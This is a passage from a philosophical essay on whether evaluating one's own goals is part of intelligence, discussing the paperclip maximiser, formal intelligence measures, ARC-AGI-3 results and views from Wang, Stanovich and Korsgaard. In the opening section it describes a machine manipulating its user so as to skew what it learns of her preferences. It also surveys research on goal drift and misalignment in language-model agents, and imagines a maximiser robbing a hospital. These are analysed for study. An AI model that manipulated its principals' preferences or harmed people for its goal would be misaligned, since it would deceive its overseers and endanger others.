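Armstrong's main subject is the risk that a machine will interfere with its own learning. Suppose the woman's machine can make 300 pins in an afternoon but only 100 paperclips, and that it follows a crude rule that sets the probability that she wants pins to 0.8 whenever she throws away a paperclip. If it leaves her alone, its best option is to make pins, with an expected value of 0.4 × 300 = 120. If it first bends her paperclips so that she throws one away, the expected value of making pins rises to 0.8 × 300 = 240, although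 her preferences haven't changed. A machine with a better model of her would not treat her throwing away a paperclip it had bent as evidence of what she wants.

Armstrong sets out the conditions under which some kinds of agent have this problem, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it completely. Such an agent would be safer than one that steers its own learning. But it would be no closer to evaluating its goals, because it would gain nothing from ending up with one set of values rather than another.

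### Language models and their aims

A language model calculates which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on a huge amount of human writing, then adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer. They use numerical scores in this training, but they don't write a utility function into the finished model. A user can give the model a goal in ordinary words, such as finding a cheap flight to Lisbon, and then ask whether going to Lisbon is a good idea.

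It is therefore hard to say what the model's final goal is, or whether it has one. It might be the flight, or being helpful, or something its developers never intended to teach it. This uncertainty could make a language model better at reasoning about its goals than the maximiser, because an agent with several loosely stated aims may have to weigh them against each other.

Herd expects future models to reason about their goals a lot. His 2025 post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines an agent called SuperClaude that is useful for long tasks and thinks a great deal while solving them. Herd argues that its conclusions about its goals would be very hard to predict, because long chains of thought would probably take it far beyond anything its training had covered. Even a limited long-term memory would let those conclusions have lasting effects.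 In the comments, Herd compares the view that models won't reason about their goals to assuming that an employee will never think about anything except the task in front of her.

An employee has other reasons to wonder about her job, though, such as wanting to see more of her children. Herd also reports that highly expert colleagues found his view unintuitive in several ways. He says researchers could investigate many of his questions with current models, and existing experiments are relevant to parts of his argument.

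### Models that describe themselves

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a certain way without telling them what the behaviour was, and found that the models could sometimes describe it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and could state, "The code I write is insecure," though nobody had trained it to report this.

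The same paper describes work by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, even when those models are trained on records of that behaviour. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a correct description alone, because a model guessing only from general knowledge about language models should have no advantage over the others.

A very small change to a model can produce such self-descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough. An adapter is a small addition to a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) that developers can train without changing the original weights. A rank-1 adapter is the simplest kind. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, it needs only 2,000 new numbers instead of a million. The researchers also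 reproduced the full effect on behaviour by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity as it ran.

They found that these internal representations were specific to one domain, so a model that can describe its coding habits need not have a general picture of itself that includes its other tendencies. A tendency also isn't necessarily a goal. A man may learn from a recording that he interrupts people, although he has never aimed to. These experiments therefore support the claim that language models can represent some facts about their own behaviour, which is part of what the weak version of the test requires. They give no reason to think that a model that knows its code is insecure regards this as a fault or will start writing better code.

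### Talk and action

When a language model weighs up an ambition in words, this is much weaker evidence that it is evaluating the ambition than it would be in a person, because the model's training text probably contains many people doing the same thing. A model could write a moving account of losing faith in fame, much like Tolstoy's, without ever having pursued fame. It could write an equally good defence of ambition if a user asked for one.

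*Foom & Doom 2* argues that when a language model writes skilful text, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would write something similar in the same circumstances. For an AI designed to work more like a brain, nearly all of the explanation would be that the text was part of a plan the AI wanted to carry out. The 99 per cent is an expression of confidence, not a measurement, and the argument applies best to a model that has only learned to imitate. Once developers also reward a model for finishing tasks, its text may partly reflect what helped it finish them.

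An agent's behaviour when its goals compete is more informative. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which a share-trading agent has an assigned goal and faces a competing one. The researchers sort the shares into two groups, one suited to each goal. The agent drifts through action if it buys from the wrong group, or saves its money when it should be investing in the right one. In some versions, it must complete an instrumental stage before switching to its assigned goal, and it drifts through inaction if it then fails to sell the shares it held for the first stage.

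Counting purchases avoids relying on what the agent says it is doing, because an agent could explain its assigned goal perfectly and still buy the wrong shares. But drift isn't evidence that the agent revised its goal. An agent that kept its old shares might have come to value them or might have lost track of its instructions, and the drift score would be the same.

Researchers could adapt this experiment to test whether the agent evaluates its assigned goal. They would give it good and bad arguments against the goal and see whether only the good ones changed what it bought. They could also edit the agent's written reasoning before each purchase. If the edits never changed which shares it bought, the written reasoning wasn't controlling its choices. An agent might respond to good arguments only because its developers had rewarded it for being agreeable, so the researchers would also need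 arguments that nobody would be pleased to see it accept.

### Games without instructions

A system can also find out what its goal is without considering whether the goal is worthwhile. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple computer games released in March 2026, tests the ability to find out a goal. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions. She might notice that a block moves when she presses a key, that it stops at grey cells, and that the level ends when the block reaches a yellow cell. People can solve all the games.

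The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists "goal-setting" among the abilities its games test, and defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. The player is supposed to rely on its own drive and on cues in the environment. However, every model's prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win," so the model has a goal from the first turn. It only has to discover what winning consists of, much like the machine that had to discover whether the woman wanted paperclips or pins.

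The scoring rewards players who discover the goal quickly. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human player's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, with a cap for very fast solutions. A model that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that a model found the goal slowly or never found it. When the games came out, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent.

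ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The gap gives some support to Herd's point about memory, since a system that forgets its conclusion about a goal can make little use of it.

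ARC Prize's *Results*, a table updated in November 2026, lists later and still higher scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, close to Astra's result with the more generous harness, so these scores are probably not comparable with 62.7 per cent.

Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which seems more like recognising a familiar type of game than discovering a goal. In another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than an earlier model.

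Practice probably doesn't explain everything. Astra made up a compact algebraic shorthand for its notes on the games, and it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. That is hard to dismiss as repeating what people would say about a game, although people invent notation too.

The games' goals are still much tidier than most human goals. ARC Prize says that the games' mechanics and goals are closed-ended and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints that Astra, despite its perfect score, interrupts long tasks to ask strange questions and sometimes repeats steps in a loop. Complaints are weak evidence, but it would not be surprising if a model that could always work out how to win a game had more trouble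 working out what a customer wanted.

Judging a goal means deciding whether it is worth pursuing, which is different from knowing how to reach it. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. A tester could have worked out how to finish a game and decided that $5 wasn't worth another ten minutes. A model that stopped for a similar reason would get no credit for the levels it left unfinished, so it would score the same as if it had been stuck.

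## Whether intelligence is the right name for what the test measures

A paperclip maximiser cannot judge whether paperclips are worth making. This counts against its intelligence only if judging one's goals is part of intelligence, and most definitions AI researchers use leave it out. Some people who value this ability highly would also rather call it something else.

### Goals in many environments

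John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition does not restrict the goals, so a paperclip maximiser easily qualifies as intelligent. In a 1988 passage that Pei Wang quotes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that the methods for solving a problem are similar whether the solver is a human, a Martian or a computer program.

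*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) draws on what psychologists' definitions have in common to define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The maximiser seems to qualify under this definition too, since it could make paperclips in a city, a desert or an asteroid belt. The longer *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses a 1952 definition by the psychologist J. Drever, who thought intelligence was present when an individual was at least dimly aware that his behaviour was relevant to an objective. This awareness is close to representing one's goal, which the weak version of the goal-reasoning test requires, but Drever did not require the individual to have a view about whether the objective was good.

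Legg and Hutter turned their own definition into a formula. In their framework an agent chooses actions, and its environment responds with observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

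These weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A polynomial can also produce those four numbers followed by 58, but a person who answered 58 would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to favour agents that try the simple pattern first.

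Suppose there were only three environments, with $K$ equal to 2, 3 and 3, and two equally skilled agents. One agent pursues whatever reward each environment supplies, and the other cares only about paperclips.

| What the environment rewards | K | Weight | First agent earns | Paperclip agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Getting out of a maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
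| Guessing how biased coins will land | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first agent scores 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/8 = 0.45, out of a possible 0.5. The paperclip agent scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 + 0.1/8 = 0.25. It could get out of the maze just as fast, but there are no paperclips at the exit, so it gets out only by chance.

The first agent scores 0.2 higher because it takes up whatever goal the environment supplies. Skill can't explain the gap, because the two agents are equally skilled. Reflection doesn't explain it either, since the first agent never asks whether the reward is worth having, and Legg and Hutter remark that its goal is in a sense fixed.

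An agent that did reflect on its goals might score lower than the first agent. Suppose a third agent with the same skill decides that the maze is a cruel experiment and refuses to take part. It earns nothing there and scores 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.3375. Legg and Hutter could answer that judging one's goals might still count indirectly. They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, whatever those abilities turn out to be, so an agent's score would rise if judging its goals helped it earn reward in most environments. But the ability would then count only for the reward it brought in.

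Legg and Hutter supplied the goal for practical reasons. If designers built the goal into the agent, each agent would have only one, and explaining the goal in words would exclude anything that doesn't understand language. Cats and dogs, for example, learn what people want mainly from treats. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that testing with rewards doesn't distinguish an animal that can't do the trick from one that never understood what the trick was. The paperclip agent could also fail because it understood the task but wasn't interested in it.

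A fairer measure for the maximiser might score each agent by its own goal. Legg and Hutter say that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. If the paperclip agent's goal system rewarded paperclips everywhere, and the agent could find wire in the maze and melt down the coins, it might earn 0.9 each time and draw level at 0.45. But a machine whose only goal was for the sun to rise would then get nearly full marks for doing nothing. To rule that out, the test would need a way to compare how hard different goals are, which is unnecessary if every agent is given the same goals.

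The maximiser can count as intelligent under the informal definition and still score low on the formula. Legg and Hutter expect a similarly low score for the chess computer Deep Blue, although Deep Blue can only play chess and the maximiser could do almost anything. The maximiser would probably play every game very well if the testers promised the highest scorer a tonne of wire to make into paperclips.

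The score also depends on the programming language. Suppose another language described the paperclip environment more briefly, so that the three lengths were 1, 4 and 4. The first agent would then score about 0.56 and the paperclip agent about 0.46, which is 82 per cent of the first agent's score instead of 56 per cent. Legg and Hutter say that changing the language can alter how agents compare, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

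*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts the formula to measure what it calls self-reflection intelligence. The new measure adds up an agent's performance over a wider class of environments, in which rewards can depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, a game might pay a player for turning left only if she would also have turned left had she lost the previous round. She has to know something about her own habits to do well. But she could know her habits perfectly and never wonder whether the game was worth playing, so even this measure doesn't test whether an agent evaluates its goals.

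### Adaptation, strange minds and educated adults

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order knows exactly how to do it and has time to finish, so for Wang it has no intelligence. By contrast, a traveller who arrives in a strange city at midnight with a dying phone doesn't know where to find a bed and doesn't have time to try every street. Her intelligence, in Wang's sense, is her ability to use past experience to make the best of this situation.

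Whether AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computation, counts as intelligent depends on the definition. It gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because they deliberately left out any limit on resources. Wang objects that people don't usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Neither judgement depends on the fact that AIXI never questions its reward.

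The maximiser does better than AIXI by Wang's standard. It doesn't know what wire will cost next year, it has to decide before it has considered everything, and it learns from its mistakes. Wang also requires a system to be open to new tasks, whatever their content. A maximiser asked to tune a piano would do so only if this led to paperclips, which might count against it. But openness means coping with new tasks as they arise, and a system could cope with every request without judging any of them.

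Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, is more flexible about goals than the maximiser. Its rules of inference are mostly built in, but its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and remain open to revision. This is a feature of one design, and Wang allows that there may be other ways to build a system that fits the definition. Experience can also change a goal without the system judging it, as it did for the rat that stopped wanting its food after an injection.

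Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, distinguishes intelligence, the general ability to acquire skills, from particular skills such as playing chess or proving theorems. It suggests that people could recognise an intelligent alien by checking whether it can adapt to a novel environment. Suppose a probe from another star started turning asteroids into identical pyramids, and within a week learned to dodge every missile people fired at it. Most people would call it intelligent without first finding out whether it had ever questioned its goal of making pyramids.

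Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also leave out any judgement of goals. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and consider it more general as the range of goals and environments grows. They argue that nobody can reduce it to a single scale without making arbitrary choices. Someone could list and weight every type of task and calculate that a machine's intelligence was 3.56, but another set of weights would be about as plausible and would give a very different number. On this view, Legg and Hutter's weights, though precise, are one choice among many.

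This is a problem for the goal-reasoning test, because calling a system intelligent "in the full sense" assumes that there is a complete form of intelligence to have. A supporter could answer that the test states a necessary condition and needs no scale, but they would still have to explain why reasoning about one's own goals is necessary and other abilities aren't. Humans can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and if dolphins defined intelligence, they might consider the second ability essential.

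Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against inferring too much from one peculiar failure. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a poodle and still be very good at recognising things, just as people fall for optical illusions. The maximiser's attitude to paperclips could be a similar blind spot. It would be a more serious one, since a system's final goal determines what it does with all its other abilities, but it need not weaken those abilities, just as locked steering does not make a car slower.

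The definition in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to including goal judgement, at least in spirit. Under this definition, an AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Most well-educated adults can ask whether an ambition is worth having, so one might expect a machine to need this ability too.

"A Definition of AGI" leaves reasoning over one's own goals out of the abilities it tests. It divides intelligence into ten areas based on a standard theory of human abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, memory, vision and speed, and each area is worth 10 per cent of the final score. Planning is worth 1 per cent, and means devising a sequence of actions to achieve "a specific goal", such as a two-week trip to three cities with limited flights. Theory of mind is worth 2 per cent, but it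 concerns what other people think. A paperclip maximiser could score 100 per cent if it had some reason to take the tests.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition of AGI excludes autonomous agency and doesn't state whether performing when prompted is enough. If it is, a system can count as fully general without ever acting on its own initiative. But the AGI Deutsch imagines might find the tests boring and refuse to take them.

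A supporter of the goal-reasoning test could propose adding the ability to judge one's own goals as an eleventh area. With equal weights, a maximiser with full marks in the other ten areas and none in this one would score about 91 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that a high total can hide a crippling weakness, as in a system that scores 90 per cent but can't store any long-term memories. That memory failure would make a machine worse at nearly every long job. Nobody has shown that being unable to judge its final goal would do the same, which is why the argument about the maximiser's blind spot matters.

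### Other names for the ability

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes three kinds of mental process. The autonomous mind responds quickly and without effort. The algorithmic mind does the hard computing, such as keeping several numbers in memory while ignoring a distraction. The reflective mind includes a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thinking, such as how much evidence she collects before deciding. Stanovich thinks that intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind fairly well and mostly miss the reflective mind. People taking these tests are given problems and told to do their best, so their scores can't show what they would think about if left to themselves.

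He reports that intelligence usually correlates at less than 0.3 with dispositions such as open-mindedness and the enjoyment of thinking, and at close to zero with others, such as conscientiousness and curiosity. A correlation of 0.3 means that one measure accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other. You therefore can't tell much about whether a colleague will listen to evidence against her opinion from the fact that she is very good at puzzles.

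These figures are weaker evidence about the goal-reasoning test than they look. Being open-minded about facts is different from judging one's goals, and the test measures what people can do, whereas Stanovich's questionnaires mostly measure what they tend to do. The farmer who never questioned farming would score low on reflection but still passes the test. Presumably nearly everyone in such studies can question a goal if they try, so the correlations can't show how intelligent a person without that ability would be.

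Stanovich has a more useful reason for using another word. He wants to keep "intelligence" for roughly what intelligence tests measure, and to call good judgement about beliefs and goals "rationality". He thinks people already admire high scores too much, and would assume that high scorers had good judgement if it counted as part of intelligence. He doesn't think rationality is less important. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he drew on Frankfurt's work to argue that people need to criticise their own desires, because some desires serve people's genes or culture better than the people themselves.

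The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a similar division on a different basis. In her account, intelligence is the ability to understand how things in the world are connected, particularly what causes what. Reason is the ability to judge whether the grounds of one's own beliefs and actions are good. A dog shows intelligence when it learns to open the fridge. A woman uses reason when she notices that she is about to shout at her son because she is tired, and asks herself whether that is a good reason to shout.

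The maximiser does examine itself, in that it knows it wants paperclips and can predict what it would do if it wanted something else. But it treats its goal as one more cause in the world and never considers whether the goal is a good basis for acting. On Korsgaard's account, it could be extraordinarily intelligent and have no reason in her sense.

Stanovich found his division by studying differences between people, while Korsgaard's doesn't depend on how the two abilities correlate. Even if clever people were always good at questioning their goals, she could still say that they were using two abilities. Her division does assume that people can judge their own grounds. Hume would dispute this when the ground is a final goal, and if he is right, the second ability doesn't exist, whatever it is called.

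### Whether the dispute is about a word

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James's friends argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once the friends agree on that, they are arguing only about what "go round" means.

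In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for detecting arguments like this. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to find something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was entirely verbal.

Suppose a supporter of Bostrom's view and a supporter of Deutsch's both stop using the word "intelligent" and near-synonyms such as "clever". They can still agree that the maximiser in the story plans better than any person and never judges whether paperclips are worth making. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was only about a word, like the friends' argument about the squirrel.

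But they may also disagree about whether anyone could build a machine that excelled at science, war and business but couldn't question its final goal. They could state that disagreement without using the word "intelligence", and experiments could help to settle it. They may also disagree about whether being able to judge one's goals makes a mind better or more deserving of respect. Experiments can't settle that, but it isn't a disagreement about what a word means either. Chalmers himself thinks some disagreements about what people ought to do may be so basic that no other words would express them better.

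Armstrong suggested that readers who thought "intelligence" implied too much could replace it with efficiency at achieving goals, and take the orthogonality thesis to be about efficient agents. When people insist that a truly intelligent machine would know right from wrong, others often reply by dropping the label and describing a machine that considers every action open to it and mechanically picks the one leading to the most paperclips. Whether or not anyone called it intelligent, such a machine could turn the world into a factory if it had enough computing power and knowledge.

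The reply is a good answer to people who feel safe because such a machine wouldn't be "really" intelligent, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one. No computer could consider every possible action, so a real machine would need shortcuts, and Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind with good enough shortcuts would leave its own goal alone. The machine would also need a way to recognise paperclips through its sensors. If it counted images, it might meet its goal by putting one paperclip in a box of mirrors. Describing the machine in plainer words makes these difficulties easier to see but doesn't solve them.

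Calling the machine an "optimiser" can also cause trouble. To some people the word suggests a device that tries millions of designs in a simulator, and to others an unstoppable force with one fixed purpose. Anyone who starts with the second picture has already assumed the machine won't change its goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Even a purely verbal choice can be good or bad. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes a use for some purpose. He judges working definitions by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four requirements: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

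As a working definition of intelligence, the goal-reasoning test meets these criteria only in part. Wang notes that many people associate intelligence with being creative, autonomous and flexible, which suits the test fairly well. But people also call crows, dogs and toddlers intelligent without considering whether they can evaluate their goals. The test looks simple, but becomes less so when one has to specify which of the five operations it includes. It is more fruitful than exact, since it suggests experiments that the usual benchmarks leave out, such as giving an agent good and bad arguments against its assigned goal. Most of its strengths would remain if it were presented as a test of autonomy, or of reason in Korsgaard's sense, and the objections about animals and toddlers would no longer apply.

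### Prediction and responsibility

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence suits forecasters better than one that includes judging goals. A harbour authority about to let a machine run its cranes needs to know how well the machine copes with storms, strikes and broken sensors. If the machine's goal were to make paperclips and it could outwit the staff, it would be dangerous whether or not it met the broader definition.

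The same authority might still want to give the machine the goal-reasoning test under another name. If a machine can't evaluate its goal, its owners can't argue it out of a bad one and will have to rely on controls, threats or bargains. A machine with this ability may be persuaded by its owners, but a smuggler may also persuade it, and it might persuade itself. A machine that passes the strong version is also harder to predict from its instructions. The ability can therefore make a machine either safer or more dangerous, and adding it to a measure of capability would hide this.

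By contrast, people don't usually hold somebody more responsible just because he is better at getting what he wants. A ten-year-old chess prodigy may plan further ahead than most adults, but few people would think she deserved an adult's punishment for setting fire to a shed. Her responsibility seems to depend on whether she could understand why she shouldn't do it and let that stop her. The strong version of the test requires roughly those abilities.

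Suppose a paperclip maximiser strips the copper and steel from a hospital at night. It knows that the patients will suffer and that people will call this wrong, and it plans the theft better than any human could. On one view, acting deliberately and with that knowledge is enough to make it blameworthy. On another view, blame makes sense only for someone who could have treated the patients' suffering as a reason to stop, and the maximiser could treat it only as something that might bring the police. People who take the second view would blame whoever gave it the goal. They might still switch the maximiser off, as they would a faulty boiler, but not to punish it.

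It may not be obvious who gave a machine its goal. Wang distinguishes systems whose designers fully determine their behaviour from systems that learn most of what they know, including their ethics, from experience, and argues that regulators should treat the two differently. If an owner rewarded the machine for cheap metal and it learned to steal, the owner seems more responsible than the designer, much like someone who trains a dog to bite. Neither case makes the machine itself responsible, because a machine can learn a goal from somebody without judging it.

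For humans, one word has usually been enough for both purposes. An adult who can plan a complicated robbery can nearly always ask whether he ought to commit it, so a court that has seen evidence of the planning seldom needs to check. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that in strange intelligences, being intelligent may no longer go together with other things that matter morally, such as sentience or membership of a moral community. Such an intelligence could also be unable to judge its own goals. A jury that heard an expert describe the hospital thief as highly intelligent might easily conclude that it could have decided to leave the pipes alone.
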